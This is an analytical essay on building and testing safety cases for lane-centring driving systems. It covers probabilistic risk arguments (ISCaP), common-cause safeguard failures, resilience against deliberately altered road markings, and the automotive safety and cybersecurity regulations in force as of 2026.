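The researchers identified four hazards: leaving the lane or road, changing lanes into an occupied space, stopping a lane change partway, and interfering with a more important safety system. They then looked for triggering events in each part of the design, including the camera, radar, maps and the algorithm that builds the lane model, and suggested ways to reduce the risk. Their analysis therefore includes the false lane, which the 2018 study had mostly left out. A separate set of triggering events covers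 drivers who misunderstand the system, misjudge a situation or act wrongly.

Any such list will be incomplete. Yang explains in a study of another Level 3 highway system that SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. Engineers can test the hazardous scenarios they know about, but they have to search for the unknown ones. A carmaker that had never thought of bright strips inside a shadow could pass every test on its list and still be vulnerable to them.

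In their 2020 study, Becker and colleagues also discuss ways to set a risk target, including comparing the system with crash statistics or human behaviour and calculating its risk directly. These all describe the whole car, but a team that trains a lane detector needs to know how many errors the detector may make, and of what kind.

### From a crash limit to a limit on errors

Salay and colleagues point out that earlier safety cases left this step out. One published template contains a sample claim that the car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. Nothing in the template connects the two figures. Their own Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) fills the gap with a chain of probabilities:

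*P* ≤ *R* + Σᵢ *Cᵢ* × *Mᵢ* × *Eᵢ*

- *P* is the probability that a perception error leads to a crash at a randomly chosen moment of driving.
- *Eᵢ* is the exposure, or how often the car completes scenario *i*, in which a particular wrong action would cause a crash.
- *Mᵢ* is the probability that, in this scenario, the detector makes a sequence of errors that could produce the wrong action.
- *Cᵢ* is the probability that such a sequence ends in a crash.
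- *R* is an allowance for crashes in scenarios that the hazard analysis missed.

Engineers next split *Mᵢ* according to conditions that affect perception, such as rain, glare or crowded streets. They multiply the probability of the error sequence in each condition by the share of driving in which that condition occurs, then add up the results. Finally, they work out how the sequence depends on errors in single frames, which they can measure on a test set. They count only errors that are dangerous in the scenario, so missing a parked car behind the vehicle doesn't count if the hazard is a collision ahead.

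Salay and colleagues tried the method on a lidar detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle in a town at up to 40 km/h. In the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 s, or about five frames at 10 frames a second, makes a collision unavoidable. The tracking software drops a vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row, so for this to happen the detector must miss the vehicle in at least 14 of the 55 frames of the longest approach. The researchers treated the misses as independent and calculated an upper limit for two conditions.

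| Condition | Test frames | Car missed | Upper limit on miss rate (99% confidence) | Probability of at least 14 misses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.00115% |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.206% |

Weighting the limits by how common each condition is gives a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per approach. The researchers assumed one approach every 500 m and, to be cautious, that every qualifying sequence of misses ends in a crash. This gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, or about one crash every 5,000 km.

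The calculation also works in reverse, converting a limit on crashes into a maximum miss rate that a test engineer can check. If this hazard could use up the whole allowance of 89 crashes per million miles, or one crash for every 36,000 approaches, the detector could miss the stopped car in no more than about 7.2% of frames. It meets this requirement in normal scenes, where the upper limit on its miss rate is 6.7%, but not in crowded ones.

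Crowded scenes account for almost 90% of the calculated risk, yet the detector missed a smaller share of cars there than in normal scenes. The upper limit on the miss rate in crowded scenes is high because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames to test. With as many frames as in normal scenes and the same miss rate, the total risk would fall to about an eighth of its current value. For this carmaker, the cheapest way to strengthen the safety case would be to collect more data before trying to improve the detector.

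The independence assumption is much more troubling. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car in one frame will probably miss it in the following frames. If one stopped car in 1,000 has a shape the detector never recognises, this alone gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 per approach, ten times the calculated total. It would barely change the average miss rate in the test.

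The allowance for missed scenarios, *R*, is also hard to justify. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an NHTSA list of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. They note that this assumes data on human drivers also apply to automated ones. That assumption is doubtful for false lanes, because people rarely mistake a shadow for a lane and steer along it.

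### The same argument for a false lane

To apply ISCaP to lane centring, engineers first need to define the dangerous sequence of errors. One candidate is nine consecutive false frames, which took the car out of its lane in the earlier calculation. Errors that cancel out or lie too far ahead to affect the steering wouldn't count.

The probability of a sequence of false detections depends almost entirely on how errors in successive frames are related. Suppose the detector reports a dangerous false lane in 5% of frames on a difficult stretch of road. If the errors were independent, the probability that nine consecutive frames were all false would be 0.05⁹, or about 2 in a trillion. If each false frame had a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability would be 0.05 × 0.9⁸, or about 2%. A test on separate images would show the same error rate in both cases.

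For the whole car, engineers could write the argument as four factors:

crashes per hour = false lanes per hour × probability that one persists × probability that the safeguards fail × probability that something is in the way

Here the safeguards include the driver. The numbers in the next table are also invented. The first column uses separate estimates for each factor. The second assumes that the same circumstances tend to cause several of the problems together.

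| Factor | Separate estimates | Related problems |
|---|---|---|
| False lanes per hour | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Probability that one persists | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Probability that the safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability that something is in the way | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Result | One crash per million hours | One crash per 800 hours |

The multiplication is valid in both columns, provided each probability takes the earlier factors into account. The third factor, for instance, has to be the safeguards' failure rate once a false lane has persisted, which may be much higher than their average failure rate across all tests. Using averages for every factor would make this car appear 1,250 times safer than it is.

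### What evidence could support each factor

A carmaker could estimate the rate of false lanes from recorded drives, if it had a reliable record of where the real lanes were. If false lanes occur at a constant rate *λ* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λT* is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100 hours, the carmaker would need about 300 hours without a false lane. To show directly that crashes happen less than once in a million hours, it would need about 3 million hours without a crash, or about 340 years of non-stop driving. The main advantage of dividing the risk into factors is that the carmaker can test a factor such as the false-lane rate with far less driving.

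Driving 300 hours on sunny motorways doesn't show how often false lanes occur on wet roads at night. Treating the rate of false lanes as constant is also an assumption, and they are likely to cluster at particular places and times. The lane detector's own output can't serve as the reference record for its test, because its false lanes would then be counted as correct.

Evidence about persistence has to come from continuous driving or a closed-loop simulation. To show that fewer than 1% of false lanes persist, the carmaker would need about 300 false lanes, none of which persisted. If one appeared every 100 hours on the road, collecting them would take 30,000 hours. A simulator can produce them much faster, but then the carmaker has to show that the simulated errors last as long as real ones. The limit on steering speed is easier to support, because engineers can calculate how far the car moves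 in a given number of false frames and check the result on a test track.

The failure rate of the safeguards is the weakest premise. Showing that they fail less than 10% of the time would take only 29 successful trials in a row, if every trial were realistic and independent. Engineers usually create these trials by inserting an error into the software, and the result depends on where they insert it. For example, a lane departure warning may work if they change only the steering command but fail if they change the lane lines, as in the Camry trial. Driver reactions are even harder to estimate.

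Maps and traffic counts can give the average probability that something is in the way, but the average may be misleading. Forks, intersections and roadworks tend to have confusing markings, and they also have crossing traffic or barriers like the one in the Mountain View crash. Engineers should therefore measure this probability at the places where false lanes occur.

Obstacles and safeguards are also difficult to separate, because emergency braking responds to only some obstacles. A careful safety case would calculate the risk separately for each kind of obstacle. It might also need to distinguish minor crashes from fatal ones, which Salay and colleagues propose to do with parallel arguments for different levels of severity.

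### How far to trust the evidence

A safety case that relies on test results must also argue that those results can be trusted. In 2019, Simon Burton and colleagues proposed a framework for judging how much a performance test contributes to the safety case of a machine-learning component, and applied it to pedestrian recognition. Salay and colleagues describe a similar approach by Picardi and colleagues, who support each claim with separate confidence arguments about the test data, the trained model and the safety requirements. Among other things, the test data should be "relevant, complete, accurate and balanced".

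The LaneATT lane-detection network's F1 score was half as high on the simulated illusions as on TuSimple. The TuSimple score was measured correctly, but it is weak evidence for a claim about roads unlike those in TuSimple. A narrow confidence interval wouldn't help, because it covers only the chance variation between samples of the same kind of road.

Confidence in a safety case can also fall as the case grows. Suppose it rests on 100 measurements, each with an upper limit that has a 99% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 limits are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The overall conclusion may still be true, because most limits will be higher than the true values and can make up for a few that are too low. But the carmaker can't claim 99% confidence in the whole argument. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that ISCaP needs a more systematic treatment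 of confidence.

Mathematical proof can help with a different weakness, gaps in the reasoning. In 2021, Chih-Hong Cheng, Tobias Schuster and Simon Burton studied a pedestrian detector that draws a box around each person it finds. Because the box may be badly placed, they added a conservative post-processor, which adjusts the network's output to err on the side of safety. They wrote an assurance argument that this step was effective and translated it into statements for theorem proving. The proof work showed that the argument lacked some necessary claims and mathematical concepts, and it revealed limits in the Dempster–Shafer rules for combining degrees of belief, which they had used in the less formal version.

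The same exercise would be useful for a lane verifier. To prove that the car stays in its lane, engineers would have to state that the verifier rejects false lines, that the line it checks is the one the controller uses, that the rejection arrives in time, and that the car has a safe path to follow afterwards. A theorem prover can establish that the conclusion follows from these claims, but engineers still need road tests or other evidence that the claims are true.

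The conservative post-processor doesn't transfer easily to lane centring. A car can usually treat a pedestrian as slightly larger than the detector reports and leave more room, but a lane has no equivalent safe adjustment. If the software moves both detected lines 30 cm inwards, the midpoint and the car's path stay the same. If it moves only one line, the path shifts, which is the error the post-processor should prevent.

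### When the software or the road changes

A carmaker may retrain its network many times after writing the safety case. According to Salay and colleagues, the structure of an ISCaP argument stays the same after retraining, and engineers only have to measure the frame errors again and recalculate the totals. This saves work, but it assumes that the old list of dangerous error patterns is still complete. A retrained network might make fewer errors overall but still produce a new kind of false lane.

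Replacing lane detection with a network that outputs a path or curvature is a bigger change. ISCaP defines a perception error as any output that differs from the correct one. A lane line has one correct position, but several slightly different paths may be safe on the same road. Engineers would have to define a range of acceptable paths for each situation and count the outputs that fall outside it. They could no longer use lane-line accuracy as evidence, because the lines might not affect the steering.

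The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added work to be done after drivers start using a function, including monitoring incidents on the road. With a large fleet, this monitoring can test a safety case quickly. If 100,000 cars each used lane centring for an hour a day and had one false lane per 100 hours, as in the invented example, the fleet would encounter 1,000 false lanes a day. About ten of these would persist if the separate estimates were right, and 500 if the problems were related. The carmaker could tell within a day which figure was closer to the truth, provided the cars recorded sudden steering corrections by drivers and somebody compared the detected lanes with the road.

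## Whether the safety case holds against an attacker

A carmaker can learn from recorded drives how often failures happen by chance, but much less about what happens when someone tries to cause them. Salay and colleagues, for example, calculate the probability of a crash at a randomly chosen moment of driving, but an attacker doesn't choose the moment at random. They also assume that every other part of the car works as designed.

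### The objection

The case against the carmaker's argument runs as follows:

1. The carmaker reaches its safety claim by multiplying probabilities, such as the rate of false lanes and the chance that the safeguards fail.
2. Engineers estimate these probabilities from ordinary driving, where a false lane, a concrete barrier and a distracted driver come together only by chance or through shared conditions such as low sun.
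3. An attacker can choose the place, make the false lane persist, and mislead several safeguards that use the same input.
4. The product therefore puts no limit on the risk to a car that meets an attack.
5. The claim that the car is acceptably safe covers every road the car may use, including one that somebody has altered.

If all five are true, the evidence doesn't support the claim.

Published tests provide evidence for each of the attacker's three powers separately. Keen Security Lab chose an intersection where the Tesla had no painted lines to follow. Sato and colleagues made their false lanes persist by designing each pattern for a whole sequence of frames. In their Camry trial, one injected error misled both the steering and the lane departure warning. But none of these tests combined a physically altered road with a full set of working safeguards, so we don't know how often all three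 powers would succeed together.

The last premise is the easiest to dispute, because a carmaker could claim only that the car is acceptably safe on divided highways "in the absence of deliberate interference". That would be honest, but somebody would have to argue separately that the excluded risk is acceptable.

### Reworking the multiplied risk

The invented example in the previous section multiplied four factors to reach one crash per million hours. The next table repeats the calculation for a single pass, meaning one drive past an altered place with lane centring on. These numbers are invented too, and 0.9 is deliberately pessimistic.

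| Factor | Ordinary driving | One pass under attack | Same pass, with an independent safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false lane appears | 0.01 per hour | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It persists | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Something is in the way | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Result | One crash per million hours | 66% chance of a crash | 6.6% chance of a crash |

The last column includes a safeguard that the attack doesn't affect and that fails one time in ten. The safeguard cuts the risk to a tenth, but a 6.6% chance of a crash on one short stretch of road is still far too high.

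The attack columns can't be compared directly with the first column, which gives a rate per hour. To combine them, a carmaker would need to know how often its cars pass a place that an attacker has altered, and ordinary driving data may contain no examples of this.

Risk ratings in functional safety also depend partly on how often a situation arises in ordinary driving. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) rated a Level 2 hands-off system that switches on by mistake on a road near a highway. They judged the possible injuries severe, the situation uncommon and the hazard normally controllable. This gives a rating of QM (quality management), which is below the lowest ASIL and requires no special safety measures. If the situation were common, the same table would give ASIL B. ISO 26262 isn't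 meant for rating attacks, so engineers can't simply change how common the situation is rated to account for one. But the low rating depends on the situation being uncommon in ordinary driving, and that reason no longer applies when an attacker creates the situation.

### When two safeguards share a weakness

Suppose two safeguards each fail in one of every 100 false lanes. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000. Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with a fraction *β*, the share of each safeguard's failures that also disable the other:

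*P*(both fail) = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

Here *p* is the failure rate of each safeguard. If *p* is 0.01 and *β* is only 0.1, both safeguards fail about once in 925 false lanes, almost eleven times as often as they would if they failed independently. If *β* is 1, the second safeguard adds no protection.

An attack can raise both numbers. If two safeguards use the altered camera image, the same alteration may defeat both on every pass, so *p* would also approach 1. A third safeguard that uses the same image wouldn't help.

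This flaw is hard to find in a safety case because each branch of the argument may be sound. One team might show that the lane departure warning works in 99% of its tests, and another might show the same for a check on the detected lines. The mistake is in how the argument combines the two results. To combine them correctly, engineers have to state how often the second safeguard fails when the first has already failed.

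Using several sensors doesn't automatically solve the problem. Khan and colleagues point out that the software that reconciles conflicting sensor data is a new dependency that an attacker can target. They cite work by Zhu and colleagues in which objects that interfered with lidar, camera and radar at once got past redundancy checks. These attacks are good evidence against assuming that different sensors fail independently, but they involved obstacles, not lane lines, and don't show how often a combined lane detector would fail.

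### Rare and local attacks

Defenders of the safety case can reply that they claim the risk is acceptable, not that it is zero. An altered road endangers only the cars that pass it with lane centring on. If each pass has a 66% chance of a crash, the first crash would come after one or two such cars on average. The police would probably then close the road, which would keep the number of victims per attack small.

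Attacks are also difficult. Zhang, Luo and colleagues stress that fooling one component doesn't guarantee harm to the whole system. In their example, an attacker sends false signals to a lidar to make a car brake. Modern sensors make it hard to fake an obstacle close enough to trigger hard braking directly, but the researchers consider it more feasible to fake a moving object further away, so that the prediction software forecasts a collision. A carmaker that relies on the difficulty of an attack therefore has to examine every route to the same outcome.

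With the invented numbers, an attack with a 66% chance of causing a crash would double the ordinary risk if cars met one only once every 656,000 hours of lane centring. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each use lane centring for an hour a day, about one car a week would meet an attack.

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the carmaker would need about 2 million hours without such a pass. This fleet would collect them in 20 days, so the reply is testable. But the cars would have to recognise altered roads, including those that they passed safely, and a car that failed to detect an alteration wouldn't report it. The result would also describe only the past, and attacks, unlike shadows, might become more common after somebody publishes a paper about them.

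An average can also hide a serious local risk. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example safety target. If the same 100,000 cars each covered 60 km a day, the target would allow six events daily. One deliberate crash a week at the same place would hardly change the total, but that place would not be acceptably safe.

### Easier ways to cause a crash

Someone who wants to cause a crash can obstruct a road or tamper with signs, which takes less skill than fooling a lane-detection network and endangers every driver. Carmakers aren't expected to prove that an ordinary car is safe against such crimes, which society deals with through policing and road maintenance. If altering lane markings adds little to what a saboteur can already do, it seems inconsistent to demand a special defence against it.

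This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the attack is uniquely frightening, but to support it a carmaker would need to compare the effort, the chance of being caught and the likely harm for each method. The comparison may not favour the carmaker in every respect. A false lane can mislead one model of car while human drivers pass safely, so the hazard may stay in place longer. Most participants in the shadow experiment didn't notice the pattern. All cars with the same software also share the same weakness, which isn't true of human drivers.

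Even if the attacker is mainly to blame for a crash, a cheap safeguard that would have prevented it may still have been worth installing.

### Limits that hold whatever the cause

The best technical reply is that some parts of a safety case don't depend on why an error occurs. In the case study by Salay and colleagues, the car could hit a stopped vehicle only after at least 14 missed detections. That minimum depends on the brakes, the speed and the tracking software, so it is the same whether the misses are caused by an unusual car, a faulty lidar or a deliberate attack.

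Lane centring has an equivalent limit, which comes from the steering. Under openpilot's old limit on steering rate, eight consecutive false frames could make a car at 45 mph drift at most about 0.54 m, however skilled the attacker, provided that the car started in the centre of the lane and steered back correctly afterwards. That drift would keep it inside a highway lane, but not a narrow local one.

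A steering limiter caps how fast the steering can turn, even if the lane detector is wrong in every frame. This kind of bound is easily confused with a count of errors "from all causes", which covers only the drives on which the errors were recorded. A carmaker that records one false lane per 100 hours hasn't shown that an attacker can't produce more.

To support this reply, engineers have to test the limiter with the worst commands the software could send, at every speed and on the narrowest permitted lane. Because a limit on steering only slows the drift, they also have to show that something else ends the error in time, which in this example means within 0.4 s.

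The calculated crash rate applies less well to attacks than the 14-frame minimum does. If an attack raised the lidar's miss rate from 6.7% to 25% of frames, the upper limit on the chance of a dangerous sequence would rise from about 1 in 90,000 to about a half, even if the misses were independent. Actual collisions would be much rarer, because the tracker loses a car only after nine misses in a row, but an attacker would try to cause nine in a row.

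### Safeguards that the attack doesn't reach

An independent safeguard remains useful even if the attacker chooses where the error occurs and makes it persist. Radar, for example, can detect a barrier whether a shadow or an attacker caused the false lane. The attacker would have to deceive the radar too, which takes more knowledge and gives the attack more ways to fail.

Showing that the safety case holds against an attacker requires tests in which researchers alter the input shared by lane perception and the safeguard, design the attack to get past the safeguard, and observe how the whole car responds.

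The driver is partly independent of the lane detector. Patterns computed to fool the detector usually leave the real lines visible to a person, so the driver can see that the car is going the wrong way. But the attacker doesn't have to deceive the driver if the car leaves its lane before the driver can respond. The safety case therefore needs separate evidence that the driver can respond in time, and the existing evidence is poor.

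On balance, the objection rules out any safety case that uses average probabilities to claim safety under attack. A safety case can still rest on physical limits and independent safeguards, but there is no evidence from any system examined so far that these act fast enough to keep the car in its lane.

### Security standards and altered roads

Carmakers usually handle attacks in a separate process. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the car industry's standard for cybersecurity engineering. Its threat analysis and risk assessment starts with the assets to protect, such as correct steering commands. Engineers describe how someone could compromise each asset, rate the harm, trace the possible attack paths and rate how feasible each one is. They then decide whether to remove, reduce, share or accept the risk.

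This method uses the feasibility of an attack instead of its frequency. Feasibility can be rated by the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment that an attacker needs. This suits deliberate attacks better than counting past cases, because engineers can assess an attack that nobody has yet tried on a public road. The rating can still go out of date. For example, an attack that requires full knowledge of one network becomes more feasible if someone shows that the same pattern works on other networks.

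UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity part of vehicle approval. Carmakers must run a cybersecurity management system, and an approval authority assesses both that system and the vehicle type. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an authority must share its cybersecurity information with other authorities at least 14 days before it grants a first approval, and they have 14 days from notification to comment. The same applies whenever it updates its assessment methods.

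Both documents define their subject as threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, and they mainly address intrusion. Most of the example threats in Regulation 155 involve communications, software updates, stored data or tampered hardware. The example closest to altered road markings is manipulating what a sensor measures, illustrated by a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. Read broadly, this could include paint or shadows that mislead a camera, but altered road markings are not named, so a carmaker could complete a conventional threat analysis without considering them.

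Different teams can therefore be responsible for the same false lane, depending on its cause. The SOTIF team handles one caused by a railing's shadow, while the security team handles one caused by a saboteur's imitation of that shadow, if it includes the road in its analysis. In their worked example of safety requirements for an AI component, Abbaspour and colleagues ask for robustness to GPS drift, camera noise and moderate weather, but not to inputs designed to mislead the component.

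### Joining safety and security cases

Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud argued in 2013 that safety cases should be "security-informed", because a system that isn't secure can't be considered safe. Engineers would go through an existing safety case and ask how an attacker could make each claim or assumption false. A later template by Bloomfield and colleagues, which Salay and colleagues describe, also focuses on finding "defeaters", or reasons a claim may be wrong.

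For lane centring, a review of the safety case against an attacker would naturally start with the assumptions that the map and the camera fail independently and that false lanes rarely coincide with obstacles. Some other claims would still hold, including the maximum steering rate, provided that nobody can alter the limiter's software. The conventional security case directly supports the safety case here, because it addresses whether someone could alter that software.

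Another proposal, from William Young and Nancy Leveson, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis Leveson developed at MIT, to security. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers use STPA to model a system's controllers, sensors, people and surroundings and look for unsafe commands. The analysis starts from the harmful steering command, so engineers can consider a worn lane line, a broken camera and an altered road as causes of the same hazard.

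A joint analysis can also find safeguards that help an attacker. In one example requirement from Abbaspour and colleagues, a system checks whether the car is on a suitable road. If the system's confidence falls below 0.80, the car must begin alerting the driver and slowing down in a controlled way within 100 ms. This is a sensible response to a random fault, but an attacker who can lower the confidence score can make the car slow down on demand, perhaps with a truck behind it, and a safety team might count every such slowdown as a success.

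Neither proposal gives the probability of an attack, but a joint case can keep attack feasibility separate from accident rates. The carmaker could use probabilities to estimate the risk in ordinary driving, and argue separately that no single altered input can cause a crash before an unaffected safeguard acts. The second claim is more demanding than a claim about average risk because engineers could disprove it with one successful attack in testing.

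### What regulators require in late 2026

Regulators have begun to require safety cases for cars that drive themselves. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted rules for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different agreements. One is a UN Regulation for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which each participating country must write into its own law.

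Under both the UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems, the manufacturer must submit claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A type approval authority reviews this safety case under the UN Regulation, and a designated assessor reviews it under the GTR, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer must also have an audited safety management system and monitor its vehicles after sale, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

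The UN Regulation, number 185, isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth do, it will take effect around the end of January 2027.

| Rules | What the manufacturer must provide | Who checks it | Level 2 included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Safety case | Authority that grants the approval | No |
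| Global technical regulation | Safety case, once a country adopts the rules | Designated assessor | No |
| UN Regulation 171 (2024 text) | Documentation of the safety concept | Approval authority, through an audit and tests | Yes |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence to be specified in further regulations | Government | No |

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the new UN rules exclude Level 2 because the safety case must show that the system can perform the entire driving task. A lane-centring car that needs a supervising driver can't do that. Regulation 171 does cover such cars, and its audit covers some of the same questions, but the documentation need not be a safety case. Like the new UN rules, the UK Act's authorisation scheme applies to vehicles that can drive without a person monitoring them.

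In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no federal approval before sale. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, invited comments on the draft global rules and on how they might relate to future American action. According to the Federal Register notice, each country that has signed the agreement is expected to start its own process for incorporating some or all of the text after the UN vote. The vote therefore doesn't by itself oblige an American carmaker to submit a safety case.

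This leaves the safety requirements weakest where correcting for a false lane depends most on the driver. In Abbaspour and colleagues' hands-off example, the safety goal needed no special measures because the driver remained responsible. In a separate SOTIF analysis, they found that the same feature could still steer the car out of its lane and into another vehicle, and that the remaining risk needed assessment.

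Even where a safety case is compulsory, the new rules may not force a manufacturer to consider altered roads. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let an assessor choose test scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the system's design conditions, so an assessor could include a misleading road marking. But SAE has proposed that, under the same guidance, faults found after sale be judged by their frequency and severity, and an attack that has happened once has almost no measurable frequency. Comparison with a competent human driver is a more useful standard here, because a person would rarely steer into a barrier to follow a bright strip in a shadow. The working group has listed the safety case requirements among the parts of the rules that it may still amend.
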